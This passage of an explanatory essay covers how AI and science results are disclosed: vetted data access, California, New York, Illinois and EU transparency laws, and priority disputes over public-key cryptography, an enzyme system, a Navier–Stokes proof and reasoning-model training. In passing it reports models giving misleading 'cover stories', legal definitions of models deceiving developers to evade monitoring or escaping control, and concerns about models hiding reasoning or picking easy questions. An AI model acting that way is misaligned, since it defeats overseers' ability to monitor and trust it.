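The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit that works on DNA screening, holds the sensitive material. Researchers who want it tell IBBIS who they are, where they work and what they plan to do. Biosecurity experts review the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement with confidentiality terms. The scheme sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it is, so somebody who needs only the less sensitive data doesn't get everything. It also allows restrictions to be loosened when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation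 to take over if IBBIS can't continue.

IBBIS, not Microsoft, decides who gets the files. A company that ran its own scheme might refuse a competitor or a known critic. The scheme also includes a plan for lowering restrictions, so the delay could end, but this depends on the risk and has no fixed date.

Vetting has its own drawbacks. A student at an unknown university may find it harder to prove a good purpose than a professor at a famous one. Journal referees also need access before the journal accepts the paper, or they can review only the public part. And vetting suits data and code better than ideas, because people who have read an idea still know it after their access ends.

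AI laboratories could use such a scheme for collections of requests that break a model's safeguards. They would need an organization with the experts and money to run it, and a reason to give up control over who sees their models' failures.

### What American state laws require

None of these arrangements is compulsory. Several laws now require the largest developers to publish some safety information, but much less than a research paper would contain.

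California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier models", which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, which contains the bill's main publication rules, requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. Before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

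*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), which AGORA reproduces in full, treats an incident as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with weapons such as biological ones, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. A company that discovered its chatbot often misled people about their finances would probably have no duty under this law to publish the finding.

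Under the legal definition, a company deploys a model when it makes the model available to somebody else to use, copy, modify or combine with other software. Giving a few chosen customers access seems to count, but using the model inside the company doesn't. A large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments for internal use, normally every three months, and the public has no right to see the summary.

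The bill also requires developers to report certain serious incidents to that office within 15 days of discovery. One such incident occurs when a model, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Some of the misleading "cover stories" that Mills reported from unreleased models might qualify. Any report would be confidential, but from 2027 the office must publish an annual summary that doesn't name companies.

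A developer may redact a published document when necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reason for the redaction allows. It must also keep the removed text for five years.

This makes it harder to hide that something is missing, and an investigator could later ask for the original. But the company makes the initial decision about what to redact, and the rule sets no date for reconsidering it. Five years after publication, the company may delete the redacted text without ever having made it public.

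Suppose a laboratory makes its model less deceptive by filtering certain documents out of the training data. If it relies on this filter when it assesses a catastrophic risk, it must summarise the assessment when it releases the model. It can redact the list of documents as a trade secret if it explains what kind of information it redacted. It doesn't have to publish a paper on the filter, and if the model stays inside the company, it doesn't have to tell the public anything about the model.

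New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its publication and redaction rules, set out in New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, are nearly the same as California's, including the five-year period. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident once they have good reason to believe it happened. The Act also lets the state's new AI office consider further publication requirements, so the state could later add them without passing a new law.

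Both states can fine a large developer up to $1 million for failing to publish a required document, and New York can seek up to $3 million for later violations. New York's original penalties were ten times as high, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. For a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue, bad publicity is probably a stronger threat than these fines.

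Illinois goes further with SB 315, its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to require outside audits of large AI developers. The auditor checks each year whether the developer is complying with the act's framework requirements, and the act includes rules on publishing the results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the risk summaries must also be machine-readable. This should make it easier to compare companies.

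The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Such an audit could catch a company that promised tests and didn't run them, but it wouldn't necessarily show whether a company's tests were any good.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act gives regulators more information than it gives the public. Under Article 53, the developer of a general-purpose model must document how it trained and tested the model, among other technical details, and give this documentation to the EU's AI Office on request. The developer must also give companies that build products on the model the information they need. For the public, it must publish a summary of the content used for training, which the American state laws described here don't require.

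Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents to the authorities. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter send the AI Office a report explaining why the risks of a new model are acceptable. They publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and may leave out commercially sensitive passages and details that would weaken their safeguards.

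| | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | A safety framework, and a report with each deployed model that summarises catastrophic risks and outside evaluation | A summary of training content; under the code, summaries of safety documents where necessary |
| What only the authorities get | Summaries of risks from internal use, and incident reports | Technical documentation on request, incident reports and, under the code, full safety reports |
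| What developers may leave out of public documents | Trade secrets, and details affecting cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or that another law protects | Under the code, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards |

European officials can therefore check a claim that the public can't. This is closer to drug regulation, which Navaie uses as a comparison for AI. How much scrutiny this adds depends on whether the AI Office has enough experts to read the reports closely and whether it tells anyone when it finds a mistake.

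### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google and other companies had made similar promises before these laws existed. At an international summit in 2024, they promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks and to disclose whether outside organisations had taken part in testing.

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 without a model card, a document that explains how a developer built and tested a model. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, Google published a six-page card three weeks later, which was the first public account of the model's safety tests. One expert on AI governance called the card "meager" and "worrisome". A longer report followed in late June.

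In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its promise. They complained that the card lacked substantive detail about outside evaluations and that Google had refused to confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google DeepMind replied that it was meeting its public commitments and that the institute and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5.

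In its reply, five months after the release, Google answered the question about the institute but didn't explain why the card was late. Google had called the first version a "preview" and said a detailed technical report would come with the final version. The letter therefore asked the company to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to commit to a timetable for its safety reports.

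The promise was voluntary, so Google risked criticism but no fine. SB 53 would now make such a delay harder to defend if the model used enough computing to count as a frontier model. A preview that anyone can use makes the model available to other people, whatever the company calls it. Google might still argue that the preview was mainly for evaluation, which the law exempts, but that would be hard to defend if people were using the model for ordinary work.

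Nolan also writes that OpenAI chose not to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1 that spring, arguing that it was "not a frontier model" because other OpenAI models did better on many tests. That argument would no longer be enough under California's definition, which depends on the amount of computing used in training. But outsiders would struggle to check whether a model was over the threshold, because training compute is one of the figures that companies most often keep secret.

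## Settling who was first when earlier work was unpublished

When one team announces a discovery, another may reply that it found the same thing years ago and never published it. Sometimes this is true. Outsiders then have to decide how much credit the earlier work deserves, although they couldn't read it at the time. They can take such a dispute in four steps:

1. State exactly what each side found.
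2. Find the earliest reliable date for each side's evidence.
3. Ask whether either side had access to the other's work.
4. Decide separately who knew first and who published first.

Stating exactly what each team found often narrows the dispute, because two teams that seem to have found the same thing may have found different parts of it. A record held by an outsider, such as a preprint, a patent application or a dated commitment, is stronger evidence of a date than a team's own files. Any record dates only what it contains, so a 2023 document that lists an enzyme doesn't prove that its author knew then what the enzyme does.

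Access can mean reading a rival's draft or just hearing a rumour that the problem has an answer. People often point to similarities as a sign of copying, but a similarity is good evidence only if it would be unlikely without copying. Suppose an observer starts with a 10% suspicion and thinks a copier would use a particular data set 90% of the time and an independent team 60% of the time. Learning that both teams used it raises the suspicion only to 14%. If independent teams would use it just 1% of the time, the suspicion rises to 91%.

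Secret papers can show who knew a result first. Publishing first is a separate achievement, because it lets other people test and use the idea. A team that later reaches a secret result independently and publishes it has still made the discovery, and usually deserves the credit for making it public.

### Public-key cryptography

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key. Public-key cryptography removes this need. The recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a different key that unlocks it. Much of the internet's security depends on this method.

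In an internal paper of January 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, showed that public-key encryption was possible, but he had no practical way to do it. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had just joined the agency, found one in November 1973. In January 1974 their colleague Malcolm Williamson described how two people could agree on a secret key over a line that others could hear. GCHQ classified all three papers.

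Academics in the United States then published the same ideas. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University described the general principle and a method of key agreement in 1976. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described the encryption system now called RSA in 1977.

| Idea | Secret work at GCHQ | Public work |
|---|---|---|
| Public-key encryption is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
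| A practical system based on two prime numbers | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 |
| Agreeing on a key over an open line | Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |
| Digital signatures, which show who wrote a message | None in the papers GCHQ released | Diffie and Hellman, 1976 |

The match between Cocks's system and RSA is close but not exact. In both, the recipient multiplies two secret primes, p and q, and publishes the product, N. Cocks's sender turns a message m (a number) into the code

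c = m^N mod N,

where "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. In RSA the sender calculates m^e mod N, where e is almost any number that shares no factor with (p − 1)(q − 1). Cocks's system is therefore the special case in which e equals N.

With the primes 3 and 5, N is 15. To encrypt the message 2, the sender calculates 2¹⁵ = 32,768 and divides it by 15, which leaves a remainder of 8. The recipient decodes the 8 by calculating 8³ = 512 and dividing by 15 again, which leaves the original 2. Only someone who knows the two primes can easily work out that the decoding power is 3. It is easy to split 15 into 3 and 5, but nobody knows a fast way to split N on an ordinary computer when the primes have hundreds of digits.

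The GCHQ dates come from the agency's own files. Such files would be weak evidence from a company defending a patent, but GCHQ had less to gain, and it released the actual papers. Diffie has also said that he heard of Ellis's work and visited him in 1982, long before the agency said anything about it publicly.

There is no evidence that the American academics saw the British papers, and how they developed their own ideas is well documented. Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, also proposed a related scheme for a course project in 1974. Hellman later suggested that the key-agreement method be named after Merkle too.

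In December 1997 GCHQ let Cocks describe the work in a public talk and published the papers on its website. Ellis had died less than a month earlier. In a history he wrote for the agency in 1987, he explained that most scientists try to publish first because their work gains value by spreading, while a codemaker's work is most valuable when adversaries know least about it.

The two groups now share the credit unequally. RSA and Diffie–Hellman kept their names, and the five academics who devised them received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour (Rivest, Shamir and Adleman for 2002, Diffie and Hellman for 2015). The engineering society IEEE gave Ellis, Cocks and Williamson a plaque in 2010, and histories of the subject now usually say that they made the discoveries first.

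This seems about right, both because the academics did more with the idea and because publishing it let others test it. In 1976 Williamson wrote in a second internal paper that he had come to doubt the whole theory, since he couldn't prove that it was secure, and he had few people to ask. The inventors of RSA, by contrast, challenged readers of *Scientific American* in 1977 to break a message protected by a 129-digit number. The published estimate was that this would take 40 quadrillion years, but some 600 volunteers with better methods and faster computers did it in 1994. Everyone who relied on RSA then knew to use longer numbers, which they could not have learned from research kept secret in Cheltenham.

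### Anthropic's enzyme system

The GCHQ case is easy to judge because the secret papers are now public and nobody suspects copying. A dispute that began in September 2026 is harder to judge because the earlier work at issue is not public and some people suspect copying.

On 23 September Anthropic announced that its Claude models had discovered a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system involves a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Anthropic had given Claude five known examples and told it to look for interesting new ones. According to Scripps News, about 950 Claude agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. Anthropic named the systems ARTs, for "array-associated reverse transcriptases", and said its scientists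 had given only high-level direction.

Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his group had been studying the same systems for four years. He had first come across the enzymes, which his group called "jumbotrons", in 2022 in unusually large viruses called jumbo phages. The group had not yet published its findings, but it had used Claude regularly for three years, and Mestre had shared drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about jumbotrons with Claude.

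Mestre has more than his word to support his claim. The New York Times examined Slack messages, figures and other documents that seemed to show Claude had been extensively involved in his research (reprinted in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*). Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, said he had been talking with Mestre about the systems for years and that many people in the field knew of them. In 2023, ReNegade Therapeutics, a company for which Mestre had briefly consulted, filed a patent application that names him as a co-inventor and covers several reverse transcriptases, including the ones he found.

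The patent application dates the discovery of the enzymes, but according to NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?*, Anthropic accepts that earlier research had identified them. It says Claude's contribution was to recognise the repeating pattern beside the enzyme, and it also counts an associated protein as part of the discovery. Mestre says his group had found both the repeats and the protein more than a year before the announcement. His evidence for both is the unpublished documents that the newspaper saw. Nobody has yet established what the system does, so neither side can claim to have discovered its function.

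On the evidence so far, Mestre's group probably knew of the pattern first and Anthropic published it first. It is harder to tell whether the published discovery depended on the unpublished one.

Anthropic denies it, saying that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to such transcripts. Mestre suggests that the overlap may have arisen because information about his work reached the model through training. He finds it more plausible that Anthropic's scientists brought more prior knowledge and direction to the search than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. He told CNN that he was not accusing Anthropic of deliberately taking the work and could not show that it had.

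Both teams used the same 2022 experiment, in which researchers recorded the RNA that jumbo phages produce inside a microbe. This overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone studying RNA from these viruses would have good reason to use that experiment. Mestre concedes that people in his field do much the same things and that coincidences happen. He is more impressed by the speed of the search, because jumbotrons are rare and their RNA genes are hard to tell from random sequence.

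Ten further runs of the search missed the pattern. If those runs used the same model and instructions, they count a little against the idea that Claude had learned the answer from Mestre. A model that had learned it well enough to find the pattern half the time would miss it ten times in a row less than once in 1,000 attempts. A model that had learned only a little, enough to help it find the pattern one time in ten, would miss it ten times in a row 35% of the time. So the misses make it unlikely that Claude had learned the answer well, but they are only slight evidence against its having learned a little. They also suggest that luck played a part in the original discovery.

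If the patent application followed the normal 18-month timetable, it was public by the middle of 2025, and a model could also have learned about the enzymes from it, without any private data. That wouldn't explain the repeats unless the application described them.

Anthropic did not disclose the exact prompts it gave the agents, which would help test the explanation Mestre prefers. If the scientists told the agents to look for repeats in neighbouring DNA, they supplied the crucial idea; if they asked only for interesting enzymes, Claude deserves more of the credit. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six people who wrote the paper were senior molecular biologists, and that the lead author had worked in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, a co-inventor of CRISPR gene editing. Scientists with that background would not need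 a stolen dissertation to know where to look, and they could also give a great deal of help in a short prompt.

In October Mestre gave the Anadolu news agency more detail, saying that extensions had let Claude access parts of his working environment, including Google Drive files and Slack messages about the projects, according to Sabah's *Yapay zekadan "çalıntı bilimsel keşif" iddiası* (2026). He again said he couldn't tell whether this information had influenced the result. He objected that Anthropic had set Claude a narrow problem and a data set that experts had already processed. The wider access increases the amount of material that could have leaked, but it isn't evidence of a leak. A model doesn't retain a file from one user's session for use in another's unless the company stores the material and uses it later.

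An outside examiner could probably resolve much of this with the prompts, the agents' transcripts and the records of what went into Claude's training. The evaluators now embedded at Anthropic aren't well placed to do it, because their terms exclude customer data. Mestre could help by publishing his dated drafts so that other biologists can compare the two descriptions of the repeats. He has begun moving his projects to other companies' models. Finkelstein expects that many scientists will hesitate to give unpublished results to such tools.

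### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

A similar quarrel had started two weeks earlier in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed in the equations becomes infinite within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, with $1 million for a solution.

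On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that such a fluid can blow up. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) explained that an unreleased model had produced the proof, with about 10,000 agents in the group that succeeded. OpenAI also published a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In the proof, a smooth outside force pushes a fluid that starts at rest. The official problem statement gives four routes to a solution, A to D, and allows such a force in C and D. OpenAI said it had proved both.

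About 12 hours earlier, according to Quanta Magazine, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge had announced their own results. Alpöge works at Anthropic but was collaborating in a personal capacity. The two had proved a blow-up, also with a smooth outside force, for the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. They say they had the result on 15 August and finished checking it in Lean a week later. Both credit the underlying approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had spent years building blow-ups with an outside force.

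Buckmaster had used several AI tools on the project, including OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, where the pair kept their drafts. He asked OpenAI whether it had trained its model on those sessions and got no answer at first, according to Engadget's *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?*.

The two sides' results turn out to be different once one states them exactly.

| Blow-up result | Claimed by | Announced | Position in late November 2026 |
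|---|---|---|---|
| Euler, with an outside force | Buckmaster and Alpöge | Hours before OpenAI's post | OpenAI recognises their priority |
| Euler, with no outside force | OpenAI | 8 September | OpenAI's agents found it on the way to Navier–Stokes |
| Navier–Stokes, with an outside force | OpenAI | 8 September | Mathematicians think it correct; Clay is reviewing it |
| Navier–Stokes, with no outside force | Buckmaster and Alpöge | 20 November | Nobody outside can fully check it yet |

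There is little doubt about who published what first. The dispute is about access, and OpenAI has admitted part of the charge. It says it began the work on 1 September after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and later realised the rumour was about Buckmaster and Alpöge. Its agents had a proof by 5 September, about 88 hours after the first one started.

A rumour like that can justify a large effort even if it contains no mathematics. OpenAI estimated that a customer would have paid $15 million for a similar effort, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*. OpenAI said the rumour influenced when it tried the problem. It might have tried soon anyway, since it had a new model to test and ran it on other famous problems at the same time.

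On the more serious charge, OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release. It thought it unlikely, but couldn't rule out, that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models. After a later internal investigation, the company ruled out any influence from Buckmaster's Codex prompts, even through training, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*. Only OpenAI's own investigators looked into the matter, though the firmer statement may well be true.

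Buckmaster found it suspicious that OpenAI had succeeded with an outside force, since he knew of almost nobody else who was trying that route. OpenAI says it assigned all four official versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, which would explain why it tried an unfashionable one. The agents could also read a stored copy of the internet, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their approach. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Lausanne, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next Millennium problem to fall. Two groups are more likely to solve a problem independently at about the same time when the field is already close to solving it.

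OpenAI points out that its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. Both sides have now published, so other mathematicians can compare the proofs, which biologists can't yet do with the work in the enzyme dispute. Different proofs wouldn't completely settle the matter, because a hint can start a search without leaving a trace in the result. Buckmaster said he did not know whether OpenAI had used his data and that he was not accusing anyone.

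The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI offered to share the credit. OpenAI says it proposed a joint release that would recognise the pair's priority, because it believed they had solved Navier–Stokes too. Buckmaster says the company proposed either that the pair post their Euler result a day before OpenAI's announcement, or that he write up the Navier–Stokes proof, crediting OpenAI's model and leaving out Alpöge. He refused both. Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher in those talks, denies asking for Alpöge's name to come off the paper.

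The proof itself has held up fairly well. On 11 September the Clay institute said that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that it would take its time over the review. Under its rules, a solution must have been in print for at least two years and be generally accepted, so it can't award a prize before late 2028. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim one.

Mathematicians who spoke to NPR believed that the 166-page proof was correct but had learned very little from it. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the written proof. Hansen still thinks the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The Lean version matters most for priority because OpenAI released it on a known date and a computer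 has checked it, which gives it stronger support than the written argument.

The version with no outside force would be a stronger result, because the fluid would have to blow up by itself. Buckmaster and Alpöge's 79-page paper depends on a file of numerical data that they hadn't released by late November. By Vale and Hyman's standard, they have claimed the result but not fully disclosed it. If another team published a complete proof first, the November paper would be good evidence that the pair had the main argument, but not that the missing step worked.

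OpenAI created a bigger gap of this kind in October. It announced that a model had proved part of another Millennium problem, the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics. But it is keeping the 1,147-page proof secret while a committee of five physicists considers what to do with it. A rival who publishes a proof next month couldn't have copied OpenAI's, but will have known that OpenAI thinks the theory exists. OpenAI could protect its claim with a dated hash of the proof.

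### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

Disputes over who first developed a training method are harder to settle than disputes over who first proved a theorem, because a company can sell a model for years without disclosing the method.

In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI said it had trained the model by reinforcement learning, and that results improved with more training and more time spent reasoning. It didn't publish the algorithm or the training data. It showed users only a summary of the reasoning, and gave competition as one of its reasons for hiding the full text.

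The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, in January 2025, with its weights and a paper that explained the training. For each question, the model writes a group of answers and a program gives each one a reward, r. The training then compares every answer with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes an answer more likely if its A is positive and less likely if its A is negative. If right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, and four answers out of 16 are right, each right answer has an A of +1.73 and each wrong one has an A of −0.58. In the January paper, this method raised one model's score on a hard mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0% without any worked examples of reasoning. Within weeks, outside teams produced a similar effect in much smaller models.

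*Nature* published a revised version of DeepSeek's paper in September 2025, after eight referees had examined it. In response to their questions, DeepSeek explained more about its data and the model's safety. Few large language models had been through this kind of peer review. DeepSeek still withheld much of its training data and code, so the published method did not include everything needed to repeat the full training run.

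OpenAI was first to show in public that a model trained this way could reason much better. Outsiders can't tell whether it was also first to find DeepSeek's method, because they don't know what OpenAI's method is. Mark Chen, then OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote in January 2025 that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His comment was generous to a competitor, but it also let him claim that OpenAI had known those ideas earlier without having to show which ones he meant.

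OpenAI's claim to priority is weaker than the release of o1 before R1 suggests. DeepSeek had published the formula for comparing answers within a group in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. The Allen Institute for AI published a method of training on automatically checked answers in November 2024, and Moonshot AI described a method much like R1's in the same week that DeepSeek released R1. Several teams were evidently close to the idea, and all of them could see from o1 that it was worth pursuing.

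OpenAI also made a claim about access, saying it had signs that DeepSeek had used its models' output for training. DeepSeek told *Nature*'s referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models, but that its base model had trained on web pages, some of which might contain text generated by those models. Outsiders can't fully test either statement, but the small replications show that the published method works without any help from o1's hidden reasoning.

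People who use the method today can cite a DeepSeek paper, but no OpenAI paper describes it. OpenAI may think the secrecy was worthwhile, because it sold a leading model for four months before R1 appeared. Its researchers, who may have had the idea first, benefited less.

### Conference rules on concurrent work

Conference reviewers face a smaller version of this problem every year, when two teams submit similar papers or a preprint appears while another team is finishing a paper on the same idea. The main AI conferences don't count work that others released after a set date against a submission.

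For its 2025 meeting, NeurIPS treated papers that appeared online after 1 March as contemporaneous with submissions due on 15 May. Reviewers were not to reject a submission because of a comparison with such a paper, but submitting authors still had to cite and discuss the paper and, where feasible, compare results. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) used a longer period for its 2024 meeting, when authors didn't have to compare their work with anything published in the four months before the deadline. ICLR also excused them for not knowing about papers available only as preprints.

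These periods start when the other work becomes public, so a laboratory gains nothing by finishing earlier in secret. Suppose a laboratory completed a safety method in November 2024, held it under a six-month embargo and submitted it to NeurIPS in May 2025. Reviewers could reject the paper for being second if a rival had posted the same method on 1 February, even though the laboratory had it first, but not if the rival had posted it on 1 April. A dated hash would show that the laboratory's work was independent, but the paper still wouldn't be new to its readers.

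Even if a conference accepts both papers, readers may give most of the recognition to one, as they do in the protein races that Hill and Stein studied.

NeurIPS made an exception for any paper that had influenced a submission. Such a paper counted as prior work whatever its date, and the authors had to cite it as such. NeurIPS also gave extra scrutiny to submissions that closely resembled contemporaneous work. The influence rule is sensible for papers, but OpenAI started on Navier–Stokes because of a rumour, and Mestre worries about drafts he typed into a chatbot. A conference could cover such cases by asking authors to declare any unpublished work they had heard about before they finished, even if only second-hand.

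## Judging a claim whose method is withheld

Being first is worth little if the result is wrong, and readers often have to judge whether it is right without seeing the method. How much the missing method matters depends on the claim. In 1903 the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 on a blackboard and got 2⁶⁷ − 1, a number nobody had factored before. Anyone could check the multiplication without knowing how he had found the factors.

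| Kind of claim | Example | What an outsider needs to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained result | A formal proof, or the factors of a number | The result itself |
| Performance claim | A model's score on a test | A way to run the system on new questions |
| Process claim | How a company trained a model, or how many attempts it made | The company's records, or access to its staff and systems |

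One announcement can include more than one kind of claim. For example, a laboratory might filter its training data and report that this halved how often its model deceives people. The reported rate of deception is a performance claim, which outsiders can test if they can use the model. The claim that the filter caused the improvement is a process claim. To check it, outsiders would need a model trained without the filter and evidence that the laboratory changed nothing else.

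Many safety claims are about how a model was developed and tested, or depend on such claims. If a model refuses every dangerous request in a safety test, for example, only its training records can show whether it was trained on those requests. A developer may also say that it tested the same version it released, reported every bad result, never trained the model to hide its reasoning, and would have noticed sabotage inside the company. Customers can't confirm any of these claims by using the model.

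A safety argument often depends on several such statements all being true. If there are five, and each independently has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 77%.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI published summaries of some of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing it used, but not the prompts or the model's name. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, an advisory panel of mathematicians had urged AI companies to disclose the prompts, the model's name and the computing used, but had not asked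 for the reasoning.

The proofs are hard to check because there are so many and few people can follow each one, not because the prompts are missing. OpenAI therefore supplied versions of some proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check them. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version in late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

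That figure can mislead, as Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who has long promoted Lean, explained in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of these the code didn't even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never said that the code covered everything, but a reader who saw "includes Lean code" could easily think that it did.

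Buzzard recommends asking four questions about any proof that somebody has "checked in Lean":

1. Does the statement in the code match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does it prove exactly that statement?
4. Could the proof be exploiting a flaw in Lean?

His example of a bad statement is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a programmer who writes "natural numbers" and forgets to exclude zero gets a false statement, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles the statement, even though no valid proof of it exists.

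By 12 November, Buzzard wrote, nobody had systematically put many of OpenAI's theorems through these tests. He had no reason to expect failures.

Errors appeared almost at once in the manuscripts without Lean code. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction in two others that depended on it. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing some proofs and correcting some claims. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI credited an internal audit with finding the problems, while Infobae, citing *Scientific American*, reports that outside experts detected the error.

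Three of some 400 manuscripts without Lean code were withdrawn. That is less than 1%, but it is only a minimum for the error rate, because experts had read few of the manuscripts. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Buzzard looked at 30 manuscripts in his own field, number theory, and found seven that seemed relevant, only one of which had a formal check.

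Even if every proof is correct, outsiders can't tell how good the model is. If each of the 372 families answers one problem, the model solved about 9% of those it tried, but OpenAI chose which results to publish and supplied the total. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Some mathematicians also suspect that the model made up some of the questions, because they seem too specific for anyone at OpenAI to have thought of. If so, it may have chosen questions it could answer, and the 9% would be weak evidence of how well it solves problems that other people care about. *Scientific American* asked OpenAI about this and got no reply.

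### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed, equals zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is ½. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician in the Navier–Stokes dispute, posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved it. He used an internal version of Claude, so outsiders couldn't run the model that did much of the work on the proof.

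They couldn't read the proof in the usual way either, because Alpöge released it only as 17 million lines of Lean code. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes the note, in which Alpöge admitted that he was not yet an expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his account of them "might make zero sense".

Outsiders nevertheless settled whether the hypothesis was true in about a day. A joint statement in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expressed full confidence in the proof and went through Buzzard's four questions:

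- **The statement:** Alpöge's code proves the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, which experts had already checked.
- **Compilation:** dozens of people compiled the code and got the same exported proof.
- **The match:** two independent tools confirmed that the theorem he had proved was exactly Mathlib's.
- **Flaws in Lean:** several proof checkers, which different people had written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof.

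The statement of the hypothesis is the part a human still has to read. Here it was short, and Alpöge hadn't written it. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had described it more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. Readers get much less assurance when a developer writes both the statement and the proof.

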